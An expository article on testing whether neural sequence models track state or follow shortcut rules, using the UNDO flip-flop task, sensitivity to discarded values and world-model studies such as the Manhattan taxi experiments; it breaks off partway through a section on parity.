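# Testing whether a neural network tracks state or follows a shortcut by changing discarded values

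## State, history and shortcut rules in sequence models

A sequence model is a neural network that takes in an ordered list of symbols, or tokens, and produces an output that depends on their order. Language models are sequence models that assign a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Many sequences contain cancellations, such as when a typist deletes a letter or a programmer reverts an edit. The right answer then depends on what was there before the cancelled change. A network can get these cases right by working out the effect of every change in order. It can also get most of them right with a rule that takes much less computation, such as flipping the latest bit, and on ordinary data the outputs may look the same for a long time. One way to tell which method a network uses is to change only the cancelled value and check whether the output stays the same, as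 it should.

### How sequence models carry the past

Architectures differ mostly in how information about earlier tokens reaches later ones. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and after each one updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state. The best-known design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997. State space models are a newer branch of the same idea, with an update simple enough that hardware can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update of one layer as

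h_t = A(x_t) ∘ h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

where x_t is the current token in numerical form, h_t is the hidden state and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The factor A sets how much of each old number survives, and B sets what the new token adds. With A = 0 and B equal to a new bit, the new bit replaces the old one. With A = 1 and B = 0, the memory passes through untouched. In Mamba, a prominent state space model, A depends on the token, so some tokens can overwrite the memory while others leave it alone. The hidden state takes up as much room after ten thousand tokens as after ten, and whatever has dropped out of it is gone.

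A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has no such bottleneck. At every position, its attention layers score the earlier positions for relevance, convert the scores into weights that add up to one, and take a weighted average of the information stored there. In principle, the first token of a long document stays as accessible as the last. But a transformer passes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers, typically far fewer than there are tokens, so in a single pass it cannot update a memory once per token as a recurrent network does.

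### State, live values and discarded values

The *history* at some point in a sequence is all the input up to that point. The *state* is everything about the past that a correct answer to any future question depends on, and it is usually far smaller than the history. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, express this as a rule, q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), in which the new state q_t depends only on the previous state and the latest input σ_t. For example, if someone either presses or doesn't press a lamp's on/off button at each of 100 moments, there are 2^100 possible histories (about 10^30) but only two states, on and off.

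State in this sense is defined by the task. Despite its name, a network's hidden state may lack information the task requires, and it may also contain information the task doesn't require.

A stored value is *live* while a correct answer can still depend on it. It is *discarded* once something cancels it, so that no later correct answer depends on it. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who types c, a and t, presses backspace, and types r. The word is now "car", so the c, a and r are live and the t is discarded, even though the t was typed after the c and the a. (Liu calls the corresponding entries in an attention layer "alive" and "dead".) Letters typed and deleted this way form a *stack*, a memory in which the last value added is the first removed. A mechanism that only fades information with age cannot reproduce this, because to suppress the t it would also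 have to suppress the older c and a.

### The flip-flop language

The smallest useful test of such memory has a one-bit state. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) defined a flip-flop language with five symbols. Three are instructions, `w` for write, `i` for ignore and `r` for read, and the other two are the bits 0 and 1. Instructions and bits alternate. The bit after a `w` is stored in memory, the bit after an `i` is a distraction, and the bit after an `r` must equal the one most recently written. In the string `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the first 0 is stored, the two middle bits are distractions, and only the final 0 tests memory. The string `w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0` breaks the rule because the second write replaced the 0 with a 1.

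The training sequences were 512 symbols long, with 80 per cent of the instructions set to ignore and the rest split evenly between write and read. The team also tested the models on sparse and dense sequences. Sparse sequences had 98 per cent ignores, so the relevant write was usually several times further back than in training. Dense sequences had only 10 per cent, so writes and reads were close together. A one-layer LSTM was perfect in 100 of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data that the transformers received. Transformers that appeared perfect on ordinary sequences could still make occasional errors on sparse and dense ones, which the paper describes as a long tail of errors. Error rates varied between random seeds and even within a single training run. Across 10,625 trained transformers, some changes to the training recipe cut the errors by a factor of ten or more, but none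 reliably removed them. Adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data worked best by a wide margin, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

This seems odd, because the same paper proves that a two-layer transformer can solve the task. The solution is *expressible*, meaning that some setting of the weights computes it, but it is *learned* only if training finds such a setting. Attention itself seems to cause part of the difficulty. Attention weights add up to one, so the share that goes to the one position that matters tends to shrink as the sequence grows. A weighted average also ignores order, as Sarrof and colleagues point out, so the latest write stands out from earlier writes only if the position information distinguishes it very sharply.

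Later experiments have mostly confirmed the weakness of standard attention and found several ways around it. Sarrof and colleagues trained a small one-layer Mamba on the same data, and it reached zero error on both ordinary and sparse test sequences after about 1,400 steps. *PaTH Attention* (2025) compared one-layer transformers. With rotary encoding, the usual way of marking positions, the error rate was 6.9 per cent on ordinary sequences and 40.3 per cent on sparse ones. A variant whose encoding of two tokens' relative position depends on the tokens between them reduced these rates to zero and 0.0001 per cent. In Liu's 2026 comparison, also with one layer, standard attention succeeded on 0 of 15 seeds, while the LSTM and several modified forms of attention succeeded on all 15.

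The one-layer models may have failed partly because they lacked capacity, since the 2023 construction uses two layers. The set-up also affects the results. The Forgetting Transformer, which adds gates that reduce the weight of older tokens, had an 8.3 per cent error rate on ordinary sequences in the 2025 paper but made no errors in the 2026 paper, where it also had rotary encoding.

Some theory now helps explain the pattern. A regular language is one that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) characterises the regular languages on which transformers trained on short sequences generalise to longer ones. The flip-flop language falls outside that class, though it is among the simplest regular languages. None of this work tested a current large language model. The 2023 team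 found rare errors when it gave flip-flop puzzles in ordinary words to language models of around ten billion parameters, but those models are long out of date.

### Adding an UNDO

In the flip-flop language, each write replaces the stored bit. After `w 1` and then `w 0`, the 1 cannot affect any later read, so a single memory cell is enough for a sequence of any length. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) adds one instruction, UNDO, and makes each write push its bit onto a stack. UNDO pops the top bit, which makes the one beneath it current again. Ignore does nothing, and read returns the top bit without removing it. Every sequence begins with a write and ends with a read, and UNDO may occur only when the stack holds more than one bit, so there is always an earlier bit to restore.

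Zhou's own example runs as follows, with the oldest bit on the left of the stack.

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards | Current bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | write 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ignore | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | write 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | UNDO | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 6 | ignore | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 7 | read | 1, 0 | 0 (the answer) |

The 1 from step 4 is a discarded value from step 5 onwards, so the answer would still be 0 if step 4 had written a 0 instead. The 0 from step 2 is live, and changing it changes the answer. The 1 from step 1 is also live because one more UNDO would have brought it back to the top, although this read does not depend on it. In the new language, unlike the old one, a later write covers a value without discarding it, and only an UNDO discards a value.

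The state is now the whole stack. The top bit alone is not enough, because two stacks with the same top bit can give different answers after the next UNDO. With at most D bits on the stack, there are 2^(D+1) − 2 possible states. That is 14 states for a depth of three and 4,094 for a depth of eleven, compared with two for the plain flip-flop. Different histories can still lead to the same state. In the table, the stacks after steps 3 and 6 are identical, so they would give the same answer to any future question.

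### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Zhou trained small Mamba-2 models on this task and concluded that they had learned a shortcut. "Shortcut" has two established, nearly opposite meanings in this literature.

In the more common use, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on typical data but fails on inputs where the task's real rule gives a different answer. *Shortcut heuristic* is a good name for it. Zhou's candidate is the toggle rule, which inverts the current bit at each UNDO. It gives the right answer at step 5 of the table, where it changes the current bit from 1 to 0. On "write 1, write 1, UNDO, read", it gives 0, but the stack holds a 1.

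Liu and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on automata, use "shortcut" differently, for a computation that gives the right state for every input but takes far fewer successive steps than there are tokens. It does this by combining instructions before applying them to a state. In the plain flip-flop, "write 0, then ignore" has the same effect as "write 0", and "write 0, then write 1" has the same effect as "write 1". A network can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs of instructions at once, then merge the results in the same way until one instruction remains. For 100 instructions this takes seven rounds, where a step-by-step reader needs 100. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can express such a solution for every task with finitely many states, with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence length. Because these solutions give correct answers, "parallel solution" would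 be a less misleading name.

The two senses can overlap in practice, because a parallel solution that training has only partly found can behave like a shortcut heuristic. The same paper reports results for shallow transformers trained on 19 such tasks, with sequences of length 100. For each task, the best of 20 runs got more than 99 per cent right on data like the training data. On the lamp problem, however, accuracy fell when the number of button presses was rare in training. A likely explanation is that the network counted the presses and then looked up whether the count was odd or even, and that the lookup was unreliable for unfamiliar counts.

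A model can therefore give correct answers about the state without ever having held a running copy of it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) presents evidence of this in transformer language models that read about the contents of several boxes. The models seemed to gather the relevant facts when asked about a particular box, rather than updating a record of each box as they read.

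### Reading a value out and testing its effect

Evidence of that sort often comes from a *decoding probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's output depends on it. Testing that dependence requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see how it affects the output.

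Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, used both on eight language models in conversations where a user replaces one value with another, such as the time of a booking. At the position where the user first mentioned the old value, a probe could still identify it with an accuracy of 0.868 to 0.898, where chance is 0.5. This is expected, because later tokens in these transformers cannot change what the network computed at earlier positions. Blocking later positions from attending to the old mention was more informative. It still shifted the models' preferences between the two values, though on average by less than half as much as when the old value was current. Changing a discarded value in the input is also an intervention, and it requires no access to the model's activations.

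## Why changing a discarded value tests a model's memory

In Zhou's example, the UNDO at step 5 leaves the stack at 1, 0 whether step 4 wrote a 1 or a 0. From then on the two sequences have the same state despite their different histories, so a model that performs the task correctly must give the same answers after both, regardless of its architecture or how it computes them.

### Same state, same future

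Call the two histories h and h′, and let z be any legal continuation, such as a few more writes and UNDOs followed by a read. If f gives the correct answer to a whole sequence, then

f(hz) = f(h′z) for every z.

An immediate read is a weak choice of z because it checks only the top of the stack. Suppose the discarded bit corrupted a model's memory, leaving it with 1, 0 after one history and 0, 0 after the other. An immediate read would return 0 both times. The error would show only if another UNDO came before the read, which would then return 1 after the first history and 0 after the second.

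The argument assumes that no read occurs between the write and the UNDO that cancels it. A read there would return the written value, so changing that value would also change the read's correct answer, which is part of the sequence in the flip-flop format. Under the same condition, the argument also applies to other tasks with cancellations, such as a search that abandons a branch and backtracks.

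The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, turns this idea into a definition of state. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if, for every continuation z, hz is a valid sequence exactly when h′z is. A sequence with the wrong bit after a read is invalid, so this definition also covers the answers to reads. A language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many equivalent groups, and the smallest machine that recognises it has one state per group.

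In the UNDO flip-flop, each group corresponds to one stack, because some continuation separates any two different stacks. If one stack is deeper, some run of UNDOs is legal after it but illegal after the other. If they are equally deep, UNDOs can bring a bit on which they differ to the top, and a read then separates them. Without a cap on depth, there are infinitely many groups, so the language is no longer regular, but the definition of equivalent histories still works.

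For tasks that involve chance, the corresponding idea is a belief state, which Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* as a summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. They point out that ordinary next-token training does not force a transformer to form such a summary, because attention lets it look up old tokens. A transformer can therefore still access a discarded value and has to learn to ignore it.

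### The sensitivity rate

A *paired sequence* is a copy of a test sequence in which one chosen value has a different setting. The *sensitivity rate* is the share of test sequences for which this change alters the model's output. If g(x) is the model's answer to sequence x, and x′ is the paired sequence, the rate over N test sequences is

S = (number of sequences with g(x) ≠ g(x′)) / N.

When the chosen value is a discarded one, a correct model has S = 0 on any set of sequences.

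Mathematicians who study functions of bits call the same quantity influence. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines the influence of an input bit, relative to a probability distribution over inputs, as the probability that flipping the bit changes the function's value. The sensitivity rate also depends on the distribution. A model that goes wrong only after ten UNDOs in a row will have a rate near zero on ordinary sequences, where such runs are very rare, but could have a high rate on sequences that all contain such a run. Even if 300 randomly drawn pairs show no change, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

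### A changed answer is a wrong answer

A sequence and its paired copy have the same correct answer. If the model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong, so the model does not compute the task's function on that pair. When the correct answer is a single bit, exactly one of the model's answers is wrong.

If a model answers the original sequence x correctly but gives a different output on the paired sequence x′, which has the same correct answer y, then it is wrong on x′ (g(x) = y and g(x′) ≠ g(x) together give g(x′) ≠ y). In this case, sensitivity to discarded values is a failure of accuracy, which is easy to miss because it sounds like a separate finding about the model's inner workings. Zhou measured this sensitivity only on sequences that the model had answered correctly. If the change left each sequence valid and its correct answer the same, the resulting figure is the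 model's error rate on the paired copies.

An invented example with 1,000 pairs shows how sensitivity and accuracy fit together.

| | Right on paired copy | Wrong on paired copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on original | 900 | 40 |
| Wrong on original | 40 | 20 |

The model is 94 per cent accurate on both the originals and the copies, but its answer changed in 80 pairs, a sensitivity rate of 8 per cent. Comparing only the average accuracies would miss this effect of the discarded bit. The sensitivity rate is only 4.3 per cent among the 940 originals that the model got right, but 67 per cent among the 60 that it got wrong, so the rate can depend heavily on which originals are included. The test also misses the 20 pairs on which the model was wrong both times.

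The two 40s are equal for a reason. Suppose that the discarded bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the rest of the sequence contains. The paired copies then follow the same distribution as the originals, so the model's expected accuracy is the same on both, and each kind of one-sided error makes up half of S. Since errors on the originals include one of those halves,

S ≤ 2 × (error rate).

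A model that is 99 per cent accurate on such sequences cannot have a sensitivity rate above 2 per cent on them. A higher rate is possible only on sequences where the model is less accurate.

Unlike plain accuracy, the pairing links an error to one particular bit. In *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026) count an earlier value in a computation as a cause of an outcome if setting it differently would have prevented that outcome. A combination of values counts as a cause only if changing a smaller part of it would not have been enough. By this definition, the discarded bit in a failing pair is a cause of the model's answer but not of the correct answer.

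The test doesn't show how the bit affected the answer. The model may have overwritten the older value when the new one arrived, or inverted the latest bit on reaching the UNDO. It may also have kept a correct stack and then misread it. Passing the test doesn't identify the mechanism either. The transformers in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* seemed to gather the relevant facts only when asked, and a model that did this without error would pass every test of this kind. A test on inputs shows what function a model computes on those inputs, and many mechanisms can compute the same function.

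### What an unchanged answer leaves open

An unchanged answer shows much less, because a model that always answers 0 or always repeats the first bit of the sequence has a sensitivity rate of zero.

A companion test fixes this by changing a live value, one on which the answer depends. In Zhou's example, changing the 0 from step 2 to a 1 changes the correct answer from 0 to 1, so the model's output must change too. The constant model fails this test because its output never changes. Testing the 1 from step 1 in the same way requires one more UNDO before the read.

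The two tests together are not enough. A model that always gives the opposite of the correct bit passes both, because its answers change exactly when they should, so the tests need to be combined with an accuracy check. They also need to cover varied sequences. A model that always answers with the second most recent write is right on every sequence of two writes followed by one UNDO, and it passes both tests there. On "write 1, write 0, write 0, UNDO, UNDO, read", it answers 0, but the correct answer is 1 because the two UNDOs remove both 0s from the stack.

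Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a similar pair of tests to study how models learn new tasks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each state of a small world a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a few labelled examples. A model that "respects state" gives the same label to new inputs in the same state, and one that "distinguishes state" tends to give different labels to inputs in different states. They note that a model that always predicts the same label passes the first test trivially.

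Their results also show the opposite imbalance. On the board game Othello, a recurrent network without pre-training scored 0.990 for distinguishing states but only 0.228 for respecting them, where 1 is perfect. It treated nearly all inputs as different, even when they led to the same board. Pre-training on Othello games changed the scores to 0.797 and 0.632. The models also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. The equivalent error in the UNDO flip-flop would be confusing two stacks with the same top bit, which an immediate read would not reveal.

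### Compression and distinction

The general form of these tests comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier paper by largely the same group. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to design two measures for any domain with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them.

The *compression* test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first sequence and checks whether the model also accepts each one after the second, meaning that it gives every token a probability above 0.01. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. The *distinction* test uses two sequences that lead to different states and looks at the continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first but not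 the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact legal only after the first. Changing a discarded value is a compression test on two sequences that differ in a single bit, and changing a live value is a distinction test.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show why both the compression and distinction tests are needed. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one seventh. With 1,000 rows, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of states, because full columns are rare. (If each column is equally likely to hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000, the chance that none is full is (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3 per cent.) A model can therefore make legal moves almost all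 the time without tracking the board. Because this model accepts every continuation after every history, it passes the compression test but has a distinction recall of zero.

Longer continuations are needed because different states can look alike for many moves. In one pair of boards from the paper, the shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

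### The New York taxi study

The paper's main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The team trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks. The state was the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

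The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted next turns were legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. A decoding probe could read the current intersection from their activations with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy. The models did worse on the new measures. The last two columns of the table show the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones.

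| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| With simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The random-walk model resembles a model that passes the companion test and fails the discarded-value test. It almost always distinguished different states, but half the time it treated two routes to the same state as different. This error appeared only when the researchers compared long continuations. When they compared just the next turn, the model's compression score was 100 per cent.

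The team also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The random-walk model's map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few random errors could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate and drew the map again. This map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's implicit map was incoherent.

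The same contrast appeared in Othello. A transformer trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With random detours in 10 per cent of moves, the first still completed 97 per cent of games legally, and the second completed 5 per cent.

### How much a low score shows

Part of the result depends on the probability threshold. For the random-walk taxi model, lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller set of trials, while distinction recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues are right that no threshold makes the model perfect, but the claim that it fails for half the states is true only near the threshold they chose.

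The pass mark is also strict. Suppose each of the 30 continuations is 50 moves long, and disagreements between the model's verdicts on the two routes are independent from move to move. Disagreeing on about one move in 2,200 would then fail half of all pairs, so a compression score of 0.50 does not mean that half the map is wrong.

A further problem is that training data made of shortest paths almost never includes a legal turn away from the destination. A good predictor therefore gives such a turn a very low probability, which the test counts as a failure to recognise a legal move. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make the same point about chess, where a model trained on strong games cannot tell an illegal move from a bad one. The UNDO flip-flop avoids both problems because each read has exactly one correct bit and the test needs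 no threshold.

Balogh and Jelasity also removed the threshold from their own test. Their adversary plays legal chess moves and tries to provoke an illegal reply, so a single success proves that the model breaks the rules. All 24 models failed. Against a model trained on ten million random games, the adversary succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts when it played random moves and 97 per cent when it chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. As with sensitivity rates, the result depends heavily on which sequences the tester picks. But the test checks only legality, so a model could pass it while answering differently after two histories that lead to the same board.

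Better training helps somewhat. Teoh and colleagues repeated the taxi experiment on the random-walk data, training for six passes through the data instead of one. With standard training, the model had a compression score of 0.65, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid with random detours in 75 per cent of moves. They then added a training objective that rewards the model for predicting its own next hidden state from the current one and the next token, which encourages it to summarise the past. The compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95 per cent.

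The most serious challenge concerns what the failures reveal about the model's internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map of Manhattan in the activations of the large random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. The model also used this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the activations to shift its encoded position to a different intersection also one move away. The model's next turn was usually the one that leads to the destination from the new position.

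Of the 146 pairs examined from the compression test, 94 had failed, but in all 146 the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. The model sometimes lost track of its position later, during the continuations. For the same two routes, the compression score was 0.983 when the destination was at most four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away. Illegal moves became about 150 times more frequent over the same range. Reinforcing the correct position in the activations after every move raised the overall score from 0.524 to 0.691.

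This also weakens the argument from the corrupted maps. That control spread the errors at random, but the model's real errors clustered in particular conditions, especially late in a journey when the destination was still far away. Clustered errors can distort a reconstructed map even if the model's internal map is accurate.

Beckmann and colleagues refute the inference that a model's map is missing or incoherent because the model gives different continuations after routes that lead to the same state. The behavioural result still stands, and it shows that the model does not compute the right function. Similarly, a model that fails a test with a discarded value may have restored the right state after the UNDO and lost it before the read, particularly if many tokens lie between them.

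In other cases, poor behaviour and a poor internal map occur together. Beckmann and colleagues reached the same 90 per cent accuracy for only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the model trained on plain shortest paths, and 17.1 per cent in the model trained with simulated traffic.

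## The rules a model might be following and what each predicts

A model that fails the discarded-value test could be following any of several wrong rules. Changing the discarded bit affects them all in the same way, but they give wrong answers on different sequences. To tell them apart, a tester has to first list the candidate rules and work out what answer each would give.

### Four candidate rules

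On sequences without an UNDO, the four rules below all give the last bit written. They differ only in how they treat an UNDO.

- The *stack rule* is the correct one. On each UNDO, it returns to the value stored before the cancelled one.
- The *toggle rule* keeps a single current bit. A write sets this bit, and each UNDO inverts it.
- The *recency rule* answers with the most recently written bit, whether or not an UNDO has cancelled it.
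- The *single-flip rule* takes the most recently written bit and inverts it once if any UNDO has followed, however many there were.

Let b be the last bit written before a read, and k the number of UNDOs since then. The recency rule predicts b whatever k is. The single-flip rule predicts b if k is zero and the opposite of b otherwise. The toggle rule predicts b if k is even and the opposite if k is odd. All three shortcuts depend only on b and k. But if k is at least one, the first of those UNDOs has already cancelled b, so b should no longer affect the answer. The three rules still use it and ignore the earlier values that could affect the answer.

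If the bits are independent coin tosses, each of these shortcuts is right only half the time after an UNDO. A model that uses one can still score well overall if few UNDOs come between the last write and the read.

### The smallest case

The shortest sequence that tests the rules is "write a, write b, UNDO, read". It has four versions.

| a | b | Stack rule | Toggle rule | Single-flip rule | Recency rule |
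|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stack rule predicts a. The toggle and single-flip rules predict not-b, which is right only when a and b differ. The recency rule predicts b, which is right only when a and b match.

Changing b alters the answer of all three shortcuts in every row, so each has a sensitivity rate of 100 per cent. Changing the live value a alters none of their answers. These tests can distinguish the stack rule from the shortcuts, but not toggling from recency. Zhou's experiment uses the sensitivity rate to measure toggling and calls it the "Local Toggle Heuristic Rate", but a model that followed the recency rule would score just as high.

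Accuracy does separate the two rules if the tester splits it by whether a equals b. The split is also useful when a model mixes rules. Suppose that it follows the stack rule on a share p of these sequences, the toggle rule on a share q and the recency rule on a share r, and that its choice of rule doesn't depend on a or b. Its accuracy is then p + q where the bits differ and p + r where they match. Since the three shares add up to one,

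q = 1 − (accuracy when a = b)

r = 1 − (accuracy when a ≠ b).

For example, suppose a model is right on 97 per cent of the sequences with different bits and 75 per cent of those with matching bits. If it has no other fault, it would be using recency on 3 per cent of sequences and toggling on 25 per cent. Its sensitivity rate would be 28 per cent, but that figure alone would fit any split between the two rules. A model could also have a bias towards answering 1, which would cause errors only in the rows where a is 0, so reporting all four rows separately is useful.

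### Longer runs of UNDO

The toggle and single-flip rules make the same prediction in the smallest case because both invert b once. A second UNDO separates them. On "write a, write b, write c, UNDO, UNDO, read", the stack rule predicts a and the single-flip rule predicts not-c. The toggle rule inverts c twice and predicts c, as does the recency rule. An odd number of UNDOs separates toggling from recency, and an even number separates toggling from a single flip, so a test with only one length of run always leaves two of the shortcuts indistinguishable. Zhou's hardest test has exactly ten UNDOs in a row, so the toggle and recency rules make the same prediction on every sequence in it.

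The tester's choice of which discarded value to change also matters. In the sequence with two UNDOs, both b and c are discarded, but the three shortcuts depend only on c. If the tester changes b, all three have a sensitivity rate of zero and appear to pass.

Changing b is still useful because it can reveal other faults. A model would answer b if it stored all three bits correctly but applied only one of the two UNDOs, or if it always answered with the second most recent write.

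### Which rules a state space model can express

Zhou's models are state space models, and Sarrof and colleagues have worked out much of what such models can compute. Their theorems describe what these models can express, regardless of what they learn in training. The theorems assume finite precision, which here means that numbers can be as large as necessary but have a fixed number of binary digits after the point.

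Theorem 1 states that two layers are enough for the plain flip-flop language at any length. The first layer records the latest instruction. The second layer stores a bit, which it overwrites after a write by setting its gate, the factor A in the update rule, to 0, and otherwise keeps by setting the gate to 1. (The paper suggests that its one-layer Mamba managed the task because the model's built-in convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, did the job of the first layer.) The recency rule needs only this memory. The single-flip rule needs one more cell of the same kind to record whether the latest change was a write or an UNDO.

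Theorem 4 is the more general result that state space models with non-negative gates can model a regular language if and only if the language is star-free. A star-free language is one that an expression can define without the "star" operator, which stands for unlimited repetition. Equivalently, a machine can recognise it without counting modulo some number, for example without telling odd from even. The proof that these models can handle every star-free language relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which implies that a chain of flip-flop-like memories can recognise any such language. Each memory in the chain reads the input and the states of the memories before it, and stacked layers can do the same.

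Test results matched the theorem closely. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 18 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 51 to 100, counting a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right. With the best number of layers, Mamba scored at least 99.8 per cent on each of the eleven star-free languages and below 30 per cent on each of the other seven.

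The UNDO flip-flop is also star-free if the stack's depth is capped. Suppose a block of instructions is repeated many times. If the block contains more writes than UNDOs, the stack eventually reaches the cap. If it contains more UNDOs, the stack runs out. If the numbers are equal, every repetition after the first leaves the stack as it was. The result doesn't keep alternating with the number of repetitions in any of these cases, so the task never requires counting modulo any number. By Theorem 4, some state space model with non-negative gates can therefore follow the stack rule exactly on sequences of any length, as long as the stack stays within a given depth.

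### A store with one slot for each depth

Theorem 6 gives a much smaller design for strings of properly nested brackets with K bracket types and at most h brackets open at once. It uses two layers, whose width grows in proportion to h log K.

The first layer tracks the depth by adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The second layer has a flip-flop memory, or slot, for each depth, which stores the last bracket seen at that depth. To determine which closing bracket may come next, the model finds the greatest depth at which the last bracket was an opening one. Sarrof and colleagues point out that this doesn't simulate a stack. The values stay in fixed slots, and the depth determines which slot matters.

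The design also applies to the UNDO flip-flop, with a write as an opening bracket and an UNDO as a closing one. A write raises the depth by one and stores its bit in the slot for the new depth. An UNDO lowers the depth by one, and a read returns the bit in the slot for the current depth. On Zhou's example, the model would go through these steps.

| Step | Instruction | Depth | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
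|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | write 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | write 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | ignore | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 4 | write 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | UNDO | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | ignore | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | read | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer at step 7 comes from slot 2 and is correct. But slot 3 keeps the cancelled 1 until another write at depth three replaces it. If step 4 had written a 0 instead, slot 3 would hold a 0, so the hidden state would differ even though every future answer would be the same. A correct model may therefore hold a discarded value, and finding one in its activations is not evidence of a fault.

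A failure of this design can also look like a shortcut. If the depth count misses the UNDO, the model reads slot 3 and returns the cancelled bit, as the recency rule would. If the count misses one of two UNDOs, the model returns the middle bit, which none of the three shortcuts would use. Such miscounts are plausible. When Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on a single type of bracket with no limit on depth, it was perfect on strings of up to 50 symbols, but no version got more than 63 per cent right on strings of 51 to 100.

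Mamba did far better when nesting depth was bounded. A two-layer model trained on eight types of bracket nested up to ten deep, in strings of up to 700 symbols, performed essentially perfectly on strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols across a range of model sizes. It clearly learned some reliable way to handle ten levels, though this doesn't prove that it learned the slot design.

Bracket prediction is a closer precedent for the UNDO task than Zhou allows. To predict the next closing bracket, a model has to retrieve the type of the last bracket still open, which amounts to reading the top of a stack. The model therefore has to restore a particular value, whereas Zhou argues that bracket tasks test only whether a structure is well nested. With eight bracket types, each level of the stack holds three bits, compared with one bit in the UNDO flip-flop.

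The UNDO task could still be harder to learn than the bracket task. A closing bracket shows which type it cancels, but an UNDO doesn't show what it cancels. The bracket models also received feedback at every position, while Zhou's models received it only at reads.

Zhou also used a different architecture, Mamba-2. In the original Mamba, each entry of the hidden state has its own gate, so a layer can overwrite one slot and leave the others alone. In Mamba-2, all the entries in a "head" (one of several parallel units within a layer) share one gate. Dao and Gu (2024) introduced this simplification in *Transformers are SSMs* to speed up training, with a slight loss of expressive power. A shared gate cannot clear one slot and preserve the next, so the most direct version of the slot design needs a separate head for each depth. Zhou's small models had only 32 channels to divide among heads, whereas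 a single head typically has 64 or 128. Zhou treats the extension of Theorem 6 to Mamba-2 as a working hypothesis and leaves the proof to future work. Until someone proves or disproves it, at least for models of this size, a failure on the UNDO task could mean either that training missed the correct solution or that the model was too small to implement it.

### Toggling is a parity computation

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. A two-state machine can compute it, but Theorem 2 states that no finite-precision state space model with non-negative gates can compute it for strings of every length.

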